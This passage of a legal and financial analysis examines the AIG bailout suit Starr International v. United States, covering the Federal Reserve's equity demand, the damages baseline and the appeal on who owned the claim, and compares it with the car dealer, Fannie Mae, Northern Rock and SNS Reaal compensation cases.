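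New York Stock Exchange rules normally require a shareholder vote before a company issues rights to 20 per cent or more of its voting power, but AIG did not hold one because its audit committee used an exception for cases in which delay would endanger the company.

The Board of Governors had approved taking the stake as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price and carry no votes until the holder uses them. Using them would have cost the government about $30 billion (roughly 12 billion shares at $2.50 each). The credit agreement of 22 September instead gave the government preferred stock that it could convert into ordinary shares, with 79.9 per cent of the votes from the day AIG issued it. The stated price was $500,000 plus the commitment to lend. The Board never voted on the change. A government expert later testified that the new terms were not materially different,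 but Wheeler thought the government had avoided a $30 billion payment and gained immediate control.

### What the government's lawyers thought

On 17 September, the day after the directors' vote, a lawyer at Davis Polk & Wardwell, the New York Fed's outside law firm, wrote in an email that the government "is on thin ice and they know it", and asked who was going to challenge it. The lawyer pointed out that no law expressly allowed the government to take the shares, but suggested that the power to set conditions on a loan might imply that it could. The lawyer had serious doubts about the plan but had not concluded that it was illegal. Another Davis Polk email that day described avoiding a shareholder vote "we don't control" as "a primary goal".

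Other lawyers had similar doubts. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told his counterpart at the Board of Governors in October that "we agree that there is no power" for the Federal Reserve to hold AIG's shares. According to another government document, the Treasury could not hold AIG's voting stock directly either.

Baxter had already thought of putting the shares in a trust to get around this. The trust was set up in January 2009 for the "sole benefit" of the Treasury, and Wheeler called it "a classic elevation of form over substance". The New York Fed appointed the three trustees and could remove them in exceptional circumstances. All three had worked for the Federal Reserve System or served on its boards. AIG had no part in drafting the trust agreement.

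The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) rejected this account in a brief to the appeal court. The bank said that its lawyers and the Board's had found legal authority to take equity as payment for a loan, that the trustees were independent, and that the trust existed because it would be bad policy for a central bank to hold and vote a private company's shares. The testimony of Scott Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, gives this some support. He had worried that the bank would have conflicting interests if it was both AIG's lender and its owner, and that the public would suspect it of passing AIG confidential information about other firms.

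The bank also has a fair point about what the messages prove, since several of them concern whether the Federal Reserve could hold the shares, not whether it could demand them for somebody else. Alvarez wrote on 21 September that ownership would not work for the Fed, "trust or no trust", but would be fine if the Treasury took the stock. However, a lender that may not own shares still needs a legal basis for requiring a borrower to give them to a third party, and the lawyer who wrote the "thin ice" email could offer only a possible one.

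Courts seldom see such messages, because communications between lawyers and clients are normally privileged. The government gave up much of that protection by defending the legality of its terms and by calling two Davis Polk lawyers to testify about their advice. Wheeler then ordered the firm to hand over its internal messages about the rescue.

### The suit and the trial

Starr International was a private company controlled by Maurice "Hank" Greenberg, who had run AIG for nearly four decades until 2005. It had once owned 12 per cent of AIG, according to Insurance Journal (2012). In November 2011 it sued the government for $25 billion. The government replied that any loss from the agreement should fall on AIG and its shareholders. The suit grew to include 274,991 shareholders and a claim of more than $40 billion.

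The trial lasted 37 days between September and November 2014. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner all testified.

Starr's most effective evidence compared AIG's terms with those offered to others. The investment bank Morgan Stanley also borrowed under Section 13(3) that month, and by 29 September it owed $97.3 billion, while AIG owed $55 billion. Morgan Stanley paid 2.25 to 3 per cent interest and gave up no equity. The Justice Department later accused several large banks of fraud over mortgage securities, but never AIG. Michael Cragg, an economist who testified for Starr, called AIG a political scapegoat. Starr's lawyer, David Boies, wrote in a brief that the government had set out to "punish" the company, as Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

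Wheeler largely accepted this. He found that AIG was probably less responsible for the crisis than other major institutions, and that its harsher treatment seemed to have "no legitimate purpose".

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York thought the comparison unfair. Most other borrowers had used lending programmes open to whole groups of firms. The AIG loan was meant to save one company from failing, and it was the largest rescue loan ever made. AIG had also never accepted Federal Reserve supervision, which banks accept in return for normally being able to borrow from it. Officials also worried about moral hazard, the danger that investors will take bigger risks if they expect a rescue. The New York Fed added that it had taken "a form of equity-like consideration" for the only comparable loan, which helped JP Morgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008.

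These are good reasons for charging AIG more, but they help less in deciding whether the law allowed payment in shares. Unequal treatment does not settle that question either, and Wheeler said that unfairness alone would not entitle the shareholders to recover anything.

A slide in the United States' *Defendant's Opening Statement* (2014) summarised the government's defence in three points: the loan was legal under Section 13(3), the deal was voluntary, and the plaintiffs suffered no harm. AIG had no right to a loan. Kenneth Dintzer, for the Justice Department, told the court that the aim had been "to save the world from AIG" and that Starr wanted "a $40-billion windfall", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial begins in lawsuit over AIG's $182-billion taxpayer bailout* (2014). The government's experts testified that AIG had largely caused its own problems, that lending to it was extremely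 risky, and that interest alone would not have compensated for the risk.

Starr also brought a smaller claim about AIG's reverse stock split in June 2009, which turned every twenty shares into one. The number of issued shares fell from about three billion to 150 million, while the maximum that AIG could issue stayed at five billion. This left room for the government to convert its preferred stock into ordinary shares without a separate vote of the ordinary shareholders, which Starr alleged was the real purpose of the split. Wheeler found that the purpose was to stop the stock exchange from delisting AIG, whose shares had been trading at around $1, and noted that Starr had voted for the split.

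### Why the government could not demand shares

Congress passed Section 13(3) in 1932. In the version that applied in 2008, it required unusual and urgent circumstances, the votes of at least five governors, adequate security for the loan, and proof that the borrower could not get credit elsewhere. A companion provision covered the interest rate, and neither provision mentioned shares.

The government relied on two broader phrases. Section 13(3) made loans subject to whatever "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" the Board prescribed. Another section gave the reserve banks "incidental powers" needed to carry on the business of banking.

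Wheeler held that neither phrase was enough. An incidental power lets an agency carry out a power it already has, but cannot add a separate one. The only payment mentioned in the Act for such a loan was interest, so taking ownership was a separate power. He distinguished a 1932 case in which a reserve bank had taken extra collateral. A lender returns collateral once the borrower repays, but the government kept AIG's shares and sold them. He also cited a 1945 statute that bars government bodies from acquiring control of a corporation and making it a government agency unless Congress expressly agrees.

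Past practice supported the same conclusion. The reserve banks made 123 loans under Section 13(3) between 1932 and 1936, including $300,000 to a typewriter company and $25,000 to a firm that pledged brewery shares, brandy and rum as security. According to Wheeler, they had never demanded ownership of a borrower before AIG. He quoted a 1934 Supreme Court opinion, "Emergency does not create power," to explain why the emergency did not change the analysis.

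The Federal Reserve Bank of New York replied that nothing in the Act makes interest the only acceptable payment. It argued that the judge's reading would make even ordinary lending fees unlawful. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, added that the judge had left the incidental powers clause with no effect. Another court had read the same words in the National Bank Act to cover anything "convenient or useful" to an express power. The Supreme Court had also decided in 1876 that a national bank could accept stock while renegotiating a troubled debt, although the bank could not deal in stocks for profit.

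These objections are strong against the idea that a lender may charge only interest, but weaker when applied to AIG. A fee is part of the price of lending, and a bank that accepts stock from a struggling debtor is trying to recover money it is already owed. The New York Fed installed a new chief executive and took permanent ownership of four-fifths of the company in addition to full repayment with interest, which is difficult to call incidental to a loan. Still, Congress had given the Board wide discretion over conditions, and another judge could reasonably have decided the other way.

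### Why the directors' consent was no defence

Wheeler thought it debatable whether AIG's directors had a real choice, and noted that courts disagree about whether a board threatened with bankruptcy is free to refuse. In a related suit, a New York judge had written that a choice "between a rock and a hard place is still a choice". Wheeler did not have to resolve the question, because consent is not a defence to an illegal exaction, since a private company cannot give officials a power that Congress has withheld.

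His main example was a shipping case from 1960. The Suwannee Steamship Company needed federal permission to sell two ships to a foreign buyer, and an official granted it on condition that the company pay $20,000. The company paid and then sued. The government argued that because it could have refused permission, it could attach any condition. The Court of Claims disagreed and wrote that officials had no business "picking up a few dollars for the public treasury".

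The government cited an older case in which a man had paid $2.50 an acre for public land when the legal price was $1.25, and could not recover the difference. Wheeler limited that decision to cases where both sides had honestly mistaken how much to charge. In AIG's case, officials had demanded the shares deliberately.

Suwannee needed permission only because a statute prohibited the sale without it, so the government was charging for relief from its own rule. AIG, by contrast, needed a loan because of its own investments and a panic in the markets. Its bargain was therefore closer to an ordinary commercial one, and a commercial lender might well have demanded shares too. On 16 September Willumstad told the directors to expect private banks to want equity. But a reserve bank, unlike a commercial lender, needs a statute to authorise what it does.

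The government also complained that Starr had waited three years to sue, until the rescue had succeeded. Wheeler answered that the time limit was six years, and that officials who had deliberately kept shareholders out of the process could not fairly accuse them of failing to object.

### An exaction and not a taking

Wheeler found that the government had no authority to demand the shares and therefore classified the demand as an illegal exaction. Under the precedents he followed, an illegal exaction could not also be a taking, so he rejected the taking claim without considering its merits. Boies agreed that Starr needed to win on only one of the two claims.

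The law professor Ilya Somin was sceptical of this rule in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court rules that federal takeover of AIG was an "illegal exaction"*. Officials can violate freedom of speech or carry out an unlawful search whether or not a statute authorised them to act, and he saw no reason why seizing property should be different. In his view, the same act could be both a taking and an exaction. That seems logically right, and it would close the gap that the owner of an unlawfully closed business can fall into. Somin's view would not have helped Starr, because the judge applied the measure of loss used for takings anyway.

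The government also argued that the Court of Federal Claims lacked jurisdiction over the exaction claim because Section 13(3) does not provide for payment. Wheeler held that a right to recover followed from the statute "by necessary implication". Otherwise, he reasoned, the government could nationalise a company without facing any claim.

### From $35.4 billion to nothing

Starr's expert S.P. Kothari, an accounting scholar, started with AIG's share price on 24 September 2008, the first trading day on which the public knew all the important terms. It closed at $3.31. He multiplied this by 14.691 billion shares, a figure that included the government's stake as if AIG had already issued it. (Other investors held about 2.95 billion shares, which is 20.1 per cent of 14.691 billion.)

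- Value of the whole company: $3.31 × 14.691 billion = $48.6 billion
- The government's 79.9 per cent: $38.9 billion
- After an 8.9 per cent reduction to exclude certain equity units: $35.4 billion

He estimated another $4.7 billion for the reverse split, bringing the total to about $40 billion. Other valuations used share prices of $2.05 and $2.29 and put the government's stake at $23 billion and $24.5 billion. AIG had recorded the stake at $23 billion.

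Wheeler objected to the comparison Kothari used, not to his arithmetic. He took his test of loss from a 2014 decision about car dealers, which requires claimants to show what their property would have been worth "but for the government action". He reasoned that if the government had done nothing, AIG would have filed for bankruptcy, most likely that same week. Shareholders have typically recovered nothing in large American bankruptcies, and regulators would have seized AIG's insurance companies to protect policyholders.

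Without the rescue, the shares would therefore have been worth nothing. A financial adviser had told AIG's directors at the time that "twenty percent of something" was better than "100 percent of nothing". At $3.31 each, the 2.95 billion shares that the old investors still held were worth about $9.8 billion. On this comparison, the rescue had made them better off by that amount, and there was no loss to compensate.

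Wheeler added that the $3.31 resulted from the $85 billion loan, so an award based on it would have made the government pay for value it had created.

The judge was uneasy about the result. His reasoning meant that the government could impose almost any terms when it saved a company from bankruptcy with an emergency loan. It could ignore the limits in Section 13(3), he wrote, "knowing that it will never be ordered to pay damages". He left that problem "for another day". Philip Wallach, in Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* (2015), doubted that officials would take a penalty of $0 seriously.

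The Federal Reserve (2015) said on the day of the ruling that its actions had been "legal, proper and effective" and that the terms were "appropriately tough" to protect taxpayers. It welcomed the decision that the shareholders were owed nothing.

### The profit the government kept

Wheeler wrote that common sense suggested returning the $22.7 billion the government had received for the AIG shares it had illegally taken. Two years later, Prost wrote that the government had gained "at least $17.6 billion" on those shares.

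Both figures appear in Wheeler's findings, but they measure different things. After September 2008 AIG needed nearly $100 billion more in support, and the Treasury provided some of it by buying more preferred stock. In 2011 the government converted its holdings into about 1,655 million ordinary shares, of which only 563 million came from the original rescue loan. By December 2012 it had sold all 1,655 million for $51.6 billion, an average of about $31 each. If the shares from the rescue loan sold at the average price, they brought in 34 per cent of the total, or $17.6 billion. Nearly all of that was gain, because the government had paid almost nothing for those shares.

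The $22.7 billion was the government's profit on all the AIG stock it had acquired. Insurance Journal's *Greenberg Will Appeal AIG Bailout Case Win Over Lack of Damages* (2015) linked it to the whole bailout, which reached $182 billion. The judge used the wrong figure in his remark about common sense, because the shares he found the government had acquired unlawfully sold for only $17.6 billion.

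Starr put the sales at $18.3 billion, according to the law firm Mintz (2017), and asked for at least that much on appeal. The figure is what 563 million shares would have fetched at $32.50, the highest price the government received. Starr argued that the government would still make a profit, because AIG had repaid the loan with $6.7 billion in interest and fees. Carrier Management (2016) reported that a government lawyer told the appeal hearing in 2016 that the profit amounted to an annual return of only 5.7 per cent. Judge Reyna replied that return on investment had not been the purpose of the rescue.

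Wheeler gave two reasons for letting the government keep the money. At trial, Starr had asked for the value of the shares in September 2008, not the government's profits, and compensation is usually based only on the owner's loss.

The second reason is open to question, because the cases Wheeler cited for it were about takings. When the government has collected an unlawful fee, the usual remedy is a refund, and the claimant does not have to prove what would have happened if officials had done nothing. In the Suwannee case, if the government had done nothing, the company could not have sold its ships, because it would have had no permission. It could therefore have been better off paying the $20,000. Wheeler relied on that decision to establish liability but did not return to it when he calculated the award.

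He might have replied that money is easy to return, but someone has to value shares, and their value depended on the loan. The sale proceeds largely avoid that difficulty, since buyers actually paid roughly $17.6 billion. But by then the company had recovered with the help of much more public money than the original loan. Part of the $17.6 billion was thus arguably a return on the later support, and giving the shareholders the full amount would have given them the benefit of that support too.

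### No loan, or the same loan on lawful terms?

The zero award depends on a small change of wording. The test is what the property would have been worth "but for the government action", and Wheeler restated this as what it would have been worth if the government had done nothing. Starr challenged the demand for shares as unlawful, not the loan itself. If that demand was the relevant "government action", the court should have compared what happened with what would have happened if the government had made the same loan without the demand.

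If AIG had received the same loan without issuing shares to the government, and the whole company had still been worth $48.6 billion, each old share would have been worth $16.47 instead of $3.31. That difference, multiplied by 2.95 billion shares, is the $38.9 billion from which Kothari derived his estimate. His calculation assumed, in effect, that the government would have made the same loan without asking for shares in return.

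The evidence supports the first half of that assumption. Wheeler found that officials were not prepared to let AIG go bankrupt. Bernanke testified that it was "a case where action was necessary", and Paulson thought the financial system could survive Lehman's failure but not AIG's. If somebody had convinced them on 16 September that taking shares was illegal, they would probably have lent on terms they thought lawful rather than let the company fail.

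The second half is much less convincing. Without the shares, officials would probably have looked for some other form of payment. They had little room to raise the interest rate. Baxter thought 12 per cent was already "more of a loan shark" rate, and in November officials cut the rate by 5.5 percentage points because the original terms were hurting AIG. But they could have asked for more security or lent in smaller amounts. Within weeks they could also take equity another way, because Congress had created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which let the Treasury buy stock in struggling companies. The Treasury used it in November to buy $40 billion of AIG preferred stock. The old shareholders would probably have ended up with a much smaller share of the company anyway.

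The market price also suggests that $16.47 is too high. AIG had closed at $12.14 on Friday 12 September, before Lehman failed and before the size of AIG's cash shortage was clear. Anthony Saunders, a finance professor who testified for the government, made a similar objection to Kothari's estimate, which worked out at $13.16 per old share. He pointed out that AIG's share price had never come near the value the shareholders had supposedly lost.

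Comparing the rescue with no loan at all can also be defended on principle, because AIG had no right to a loan. If a court assumes that AIG would have received one without giving up any shares, it gives the shareholders the benefit of a better deal than anyone had offered them. They would keep the gain from a public rescue even though taxpayers had carried the risk.

That argument goes too far because it treats the rescue as a package that shareholders must accept or reject as a whole. On that basis, officials who save a company can attach an unlawful demand and offset the harm it causes with the benefits of the rescue. The lawful-loan comparison fits Starr's complaint better because it isolates the part of the deal that the judge found illegal. But it would not have justified $35.4 billion. The sum would have depended on what other terms officials would have set, and Starr had the burden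 of proving its loss. A court using this comparison could have awarded far less than Starr wanted, or nothing if the evidence was too weak.

A Supreme Court decision one week after the ruling gave Starr a new argument. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules required raisin handlers to set aside part of the crop for the government to stabilise prices. The government argued that any award should account for the higher prices the growers received. The Court refused to speculate about what prices would otherwise have been, and held that compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking. The Harvard Law Review comment argued that this probably called the zero award into question, since Starr could now ask for the market value of the AIG shares without discussing a hypothetical bankruptcy.

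*Horne* helps Starr, but perhaps less than the comment suggests. Raisins would still have been worth something without the government's programme, even if their price had been lower, whereas on Wheeler's findings AIG's shares would have been worth nothing without the loan. *Horne* also left room for courts to set a benefit against the loss in some cases, and a loan that saved the company is a much more direct benefit than steadier raisin prices.

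The appeal court did not choose between the two baselines, because it vacated the ruling in 2017 on the ground that the claim belonged to AIG. Prost wrote in a footnote, though, that the parties "fervently dispute" what the shares would have been worth without the dilution. She also noted "the oddity of saying" that diluting a shareholder's stake does not injure the shareholder.

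## 2014 to 2026: the AIG appeal and other claims arising from financial rescues

Both sides appealed against the AIG ruling, Starr because the trial judge had refused to award it money and the government because he had found its actions illegal. On 9 May 2017 the Federal Circuit set aside the finding of illegality without deciding whether the Federal Reserve had been entitled to demand AIG's shares. Chief Judge Prost wrote that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue.

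Starr had lost at trial because it could not show that it would have been better off without the government's action, and it lost on appeal because it was the wrong party to bring the claim. Car dealers, mortgage-company shareholders and European bank investors have since faced one or both of these obstacles.

### Why the claim belonged to AIG

Starr relied on federal law, but Prost applied the company law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, to decide who owned the claim. Delaware courts ask who suffered the harm and who would receive any compensation.

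Suppose a company worth $100 million has 100 million shares, and it issues another 400 million to an outsider for nothing. Each existing share falls from $1 to 20 cents. The existing shareholders lose, but Delaware courts normally treat this as a wrong to the company, which has given away shares it could have sold. The usual remedy is to pay the company, which benefits the shareholders by raising the value of their shares.

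That remedy would have done little for the people who owned AIG in September 2008. The government eventually sold about 1,655 million shares, while other holders had roughly 150 million, so a later payment to AIG would mostly have benefited the investors who bought the government's shares. Even if none of the old shareholders had sold, they would have received only about 8 per cent of the benefit.

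Starr argued that the government had in effect seized four of every five shares from each shareholder. Prost saw a material difference between issuing new shares and transferring existing ones, because the dilution from new shares reaches every holder equally, through the company. The distinction is well established, but either method would have left Starr with the same fraction of AIG. Under Prost's reasoning, a shareholder's right to sue can depend on which method officials choose.

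Delaware also recognised an exception at the time that let the other shareholders sue in their own right if a controlling shareholder made the company issue it shares too cheaply. Starr said that the government had controlled AIG from 16 September, when it dictated the terms of the loan. Prost replied that bargaining power is not control. A lender that can say "take it or leave it" owes no duty of loyalty to the borrower's shareholders, and Starr had not shown that the government was actually directing AIG's affairs.

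That is persuasive for 16 September, when the directors could still have chosen bankruptcy, but less so for the following days. By the time AIG signed the credit agreement on 22 September, it had a chief executive whom the Treasury had found, and the government had changed its demand from warrants to voting stock. Starr's lawyers, Clement, Hicks and colleagues, added in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) that AIG had already borrowed $37 billion, which it would have had to repay if the directors had refused the new terms.

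A future shareholder could not use this exception because the Delaware Supreme Court abolished it in *Brookfield Asset Management v. Rosson* (2021), after deciding that the ordinary two-question test was enough.

Starr's other arguments also failed. Starr argued that the government had deprived shareholders of a vote that might have blocked the deal. Prost held that Starr had waived this point, and noted that Starr had only ever claimed the market value of the stock, not the value of a vote. Starr also argued that officials had set out to punish the shareholders. Paulson had testified that the terms "did indeed punish the shareholders" but that he had not meant this vindictively, since shareholders are supposed to bear the losses when a company fails. Prost saw no reason why officials' motives should affect who owned the claim.

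### What AIG's directors gave up

Starr also tried to bring a derivative claim, which is a claim on AIG's behalf. In late 2012 it asked AIG's directors to sue or to let Starr do so. They refused unanimously in January 2013, after the government had sold its last AIG shares. Under Delaware law Starr could go ahead only if the refusal was wrongful, and courts presume that directors made such decisions honestly and on proper information. The trial judge found that AIG's board had acted in an "informed, transparent, rational, and exemplary fashion" and dismissed the derivative claim.

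Starr did not appeal that dismissal, so its case depended entirely on having a claim of its own. The Federal Circuit held that it had none, which left nobody to pursue the matter. The directors had in effect given up a claim that Starr valued at tens of billions of dollars, and no court decided whether AIG would have won.

Directors can have sound reasons for such a refusal, since a lawsuit costs money and may antagonise a government that regulates the company. AIG's directors had another reason in the loan agreement, which, according to Clement and colleagues, made AIG waive its right to sue and promise to cover the Federal Reserve's costs if anyone challenged the deal. They also pointed to a footnote in which the trial judge mentioned "threatening statements" that government lawyers had made to board members.

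In *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), the government's lawyers, Francisco, Readler and colleagues, called the suggestion of interference meritless. They wrote that if the indemnity was improper, Starr could have demanded that AIG sue to cancel it, and could then have challenged any refusal. That is a fair answer to Starr, which had passed up the chance. It is less reassuring for future rescues, because a government that drafts the loan agreement can make the borrower less willing to sue.

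### What the appeal court left undecided

Because Starr had no right to bring the claim, Prost saw no need to decide whether Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to take shares, or what damages would follow if it did not. She vacated the trial judge's rulings on both points and told him to dismiss the claim.

The appeals court did decide the smaller claim, about the reverse stock split, on its merits. The government accepted that the other shareholders could sue over the split directly, because it held most of the votes by June 2009. They lost because the evidence supported the trial judge's finding that the split was meant to keep AIG on the stock exchange. The government waited well over a year after the split to convert its shares.

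Judge Evan Wallach agreed with the result but wrote separately because he thought the trial court should never have heard the illegal exaction claim. The Takings Clause expressly requires payment, but an illegal exaction claim rests on another part of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law and does not mention money. Wallach would therefore have required Starr to identify a statute that could fairly be read as requiring payment. Section 13(3) lets the Federal Reserve lend in a crisis, but he found nothing in it that entitled a borrower to payment if the loan terms were unlawful.

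Wallach thought the trial judge's reasons for implying such a promise described what the law should do, not what Congress had done. He also complained that the judge had put off the question until after a long trial and years of costly litigation.

Wallach's view would greatly narrow the remedy. Statutes that limit officials' powers seldom say what happens when officials exceed those limits, so many people who handed over property in response to an unlawful demand would have no claim for money. The majority left the question open, and Wallach regretted that it had not clarified the law.

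Wallach also thought the Federal Reserve was entitled to the shares, because the statute required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank and lenders commonly take shares as security. He cited a regulation that lets national banks accept a share of a borrower's profits, or warrants, in return for a loan. But the government kept AIG's shares after repayment, so they were not security in the usual sense. The regulation also forbids the bank to exercise its warrants, whereas the government took voting control. Wallach has a better point about some of the evidence. The trial judge had relied on draft memoranda that seemed to record the doubts of Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve Board's general counsel, but Alvarez's subordinates had written the drafts and he had struck out the relevant passages.

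### The Supreme Court declines the case

In October 2017 Starr asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. Clement and colleagues relied mainly on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) rather than Delaware law. In *Lexmark*, the Court had criticised judges for turning away cases on grounds of prudence when the Constitution allowed them to decide. The Federal Circuit had called its rule against asserting other people's rights "prudential". Clement and colleagues argued that Starr had suffered a real loss and that Congress had set up the Court of Federal Claims to award money for this kind of wrong. They warned that one of the largest seizures of private property in history would otherwise escape review.

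They also said, mistakenly, that the trial judge had found a desire to penalise AIG's shareholders. The words they quoted come from Prost's description of some of the testimony, and she then said that the trial judge had reached no such conclusion.

Francisco and colleagues replied that Starr was suing on a claim that belonged to AIG, whether judges called the rule one of prudence, of constitutional law or of the merits. They added that Starr had not cited *Lexmark* in the court below, and argued that directors would lose control over an ordinary business decision if shareholders could sue whenever they disliked a company's deal with the government. Their position seems stronger than Starr's, because the claim would still belong to AIG even if *Lexmark* changed the reason for dismissing the case.

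The government's brief added that the private banks that tried to rescue AIG on the night of 15 September had drafted a $75 billion loan that would also have given them 79.9 per cent of the company. They decided that lending was too risky even on those terms. This bears on the choice of baseline because it makes it hard to believe that AIG could have borrowed $85 billion on otherwise similar terms without giving up something of comparable value, though it does not make the Federal Reserve's demand lawful.

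Francisco and colleagues also cited Geithner's testimony that if AIG had rejected the terms, the government would have offered nothing more and AIG would presumably have gone bankrupt. This testimony only partly supports the trial judge's comparison with no loan at all. Geithner was describing what would have happened if AIG had refused, and he was not asked what would have happened if the law had barred officials from demanding shares.

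The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 26 March 2018. It gave no reasons, and a refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the lower court's decision.

### What *Starr* is now authority for

The Federal Circuit's ruling, which binds the Court of Federal Claims, establishes that when a company issues new shares to the government on unfair or unlawful terms, the company owns the claim and its existing shareholders normally do not. Lawyers can still quote the trial judge's finding that the Federal Reserve broke the law, but neither that finding nor his decision to award no damages has legal force. *Starr* is therefore not a binding precedent for calculating compensation by comparing what happened in a rescue with what would have happened without one.

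No appeal court has decided whether Section 13(3) allowed the government to take shares. As evidence that it did, Prost mentioned an October 2008 law in which Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to report any "warrants or any other potential equity" it received for such loans. This suggests that legislators thought it could receive them. But Congress passed that law after the AIG deal, and a duty to report something is weak evidence of a power to demand it. The question matters less now, because since 2010 Section 13(3) has allowed only lending programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, not loans designed to save one company.

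### The car dealers: a claim of their own, but no loss

The car dealers did not have Starr's problem over who could sue. General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were close to collapse in late 2008, so the government lent GM $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion. It then rejected their recovery plans, partly because it thought they had too many dealers. State and federal laws protected dealers' franchises, but a company in bankruptcy can cancel contracts. Both companies filed for bankruptcy in 2009, received another $38 billion and dropped many dealers, with GM alone selecting 1,454.

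Car dealers sued the government for taking their franchises. The claims were clearly their own because they had signed the franchise contracts themselves, but they still had to show that the government was responsible for what the car makers had done. In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States*, Dyk (2014) held for the Federal Circuit that the government may have to pay if it coerces one company into destroying another's property, but not if it only persuades the company to do so. Whether a loan condition amounts to coercion depends on the facts, such as whether the company could have survived without the money and whether it would have cut the dealers anyway. One of the dealers' lawyers later described the claim to F&I and Showroom as "economic coercion".

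Dyk also required the dealers to show what their franchises would have been worth if the government had not acted, a test of loss that the AIG trial judge later used. He reasoned that if GM and Chrysler would have collapsed without public money, the franchises would have become worthless anyway and the dealers had lost nothing. He let them amend their claims to explain why this was wrong.

The Chrysler dealers went to trial in 2019 and lost. The judge found that the government had not coerced Chrysler and that the franchises would have had no value without the rescue. The Federal Circuit upheld the result in December 2020, relying only on the second finding, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2021.

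By 2024 all but three of the GM dealers had given up. Those three dropped the argument that the government had regulated their property too severely and claimed instead that it had appropriated their franchises outright. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims dismissed that claim in *Colonial Chevrolet Co., Inc., et al. v. The United States* (2025) because the government had never taken the dealers' place and used their contracts, which GM had ended. After nearly fifteen years, the dealers had received nothing from the government. Their new argument had been unlikely to help anyway, since the Federal Circuit had said in the Chrysler case that either kind of claim fails if the franchise would have had no value without the rescue.

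The no-rescue baseline is harder to defend here than in the AIG case. AIG's shareholders kept a fifth of the rescued company, whereas the dealers who lost their franchises got none of the benefit. The car makers, their workers and the surviving dealers gained partly at the expense of the dropped dealers, which is close to the unfairness that Justice Black described in *Armstrong*. A court could have compared the dropped dealers with those GM and Chrysler kept. The government answers that a rescue with too many dealers might have failed, leaving everyone with nothing. That might be right, but a court would need evidence about whether the closures were necessary, and comparing the dealers' position with no rescue at all makes that evidence irrelevant.

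### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: payment under a contract

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of both as conservator to restore them to health. The Treasury promised them money in return for a new class of stock that paid a 10 per cent dividend, and warrants to buy 79.9 per cent of their ordinary shares. In August 2012, as the companies were returning to profit, the agency and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with one that took almost everything the companies earned. Investors call this the net worth sweep. Over the next few years the companies paid over $100 billion more than they would have under the old dividend.

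The shareholders first tried to have the sweep set aside. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the sweep was within the agency's powers because Congress had let the conservator act in the public's interest, not only the companies'. The Court agreed with the shareholders that the law unconstitutionally limited the President's power to dismiss the agency's director. It held that shareholders could bring this claim themselves, but it did not undo the sweep.

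Other shareholders sought compensation in *Fairholme Funds v. United States*, but the Federal Circuit rejected their claims in 2022. Following *Starr*, it held that the money had come from the companies, so the illegal exaction claim belonged to them. This result was harsher than in AIG's case because AIG had an independent board that could have sued, whereas the agency that had agreed to the sweep also controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The court also rejected the takings claims because once the companies were in conservatorship, their shareholders had no right to exclude the government from the companies' earnings.

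A separate group of investors finally won on a contract claim. Their shares carried an implied promise that the companies would treat shareholders fairly, and they argued in a Washington federal court that the sweep had broken it. Shareholders could enforce that promise themselves, without needing the companies to sue. In August 2023 a jury awarded them $612.4 million.

The baseline also differed. The investors accepted the 2008 rescue and challenged only the change to its terms four years later, so nobody had to estimate what would have happened that autumn without a rescue. They measured their loss by the fall in share prices when the government announced the change, and on that basis asked for about $1.6 billion. The award was tiny compared with what the Treasury had collected, but it shows how much a claimant gains by challenging a single later decision when there are market prices from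 before and after it.

### Northern Rock and SNS Reaal: two nationalised banks

European governments also nationalised failing banks, and their courts had to decide what the old owners had lost. The British bank Northern Rock ran short of cash in September 2007 and survived on loans from the Bank of England. The government nationalised it in February 2008. Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that the bank had lost all its public support and could not continue in business. The valuer therefore valued the shares at zero.

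The shareholders argued that the bank had been solvent, and that these assumptions let the state take a viable business for nothing. After losing in the English courts, a group of them went to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected their complaint in *Grainger v. United Kingdom* (2012), and the shareholders received nothing. The judges reasoned that the shareholders had no right to public support and so no right to the value it had preserved. Paying them for that value might also have encouraged other banks to rely on a rescue.

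AIG's shareholders lost because of the same comparison, but it has a firmer basis in the British case, where Parliament had chosen it openly before the valuation and nobody had found the nationalisation unlawful. The British case is therefore little help in deciding what officials should pay when they attach an unlawful condition to a rescue.

The Dutch government nationalised the bank and insurance group SNS Reaal in February 2013. It took the shares and the subordinated bonds (debts repaid only after ordinary creditors) and offered their owners nothing. Investors contested the offer. A specialist chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal appointed experts to work out what would have happened without nationalisation. The experts expected bankruptcy and estimated what a liquidator could have raised by selling the group's assets. In 2021 the court awarded the bondholders about €805 million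 plus interest, and the shareholders nothing.

Both valuations assumed that the bank would have failed. The Dutch result shows that this assumption can still lead to an award, because a failed company may have assets left and some investors are paid before others. A court should therefore have the amount calculated rather than assume that bankruptcy would have left investors with nothing.

### The "no creditor worse off" rule

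The European Union turned this kind of comparison into a general rule in 2014. Under its bank resolution directive, authorities can sell a failing bank, write down its debts or convert them into shares without an ordinary bankruptcy. Afterwards, an independent valuer estimates what each group of investors would have received if the bank had gone bankrupt on the day it entered resolution. If a group received less than that, a fund financed by banks pays the difference. Lawyers call this the "no creditor worse off" rule, although it also covers shareholders.

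Suppose a bank owes €80 million to ordinary creditors and €20 million to subordinated bondholders. The authorities cancel the subordinated bonds and sell the bank. The valuer finds that a liquidator would have raised €86 million:

- Ordinary creditors would have received their €80 million in full.
- Subordinated bondholders would have shared the remaining €6 million, or 30 cents per euro.
- The resolution gave the bondholders nothing, so the fund owes them €6 million.

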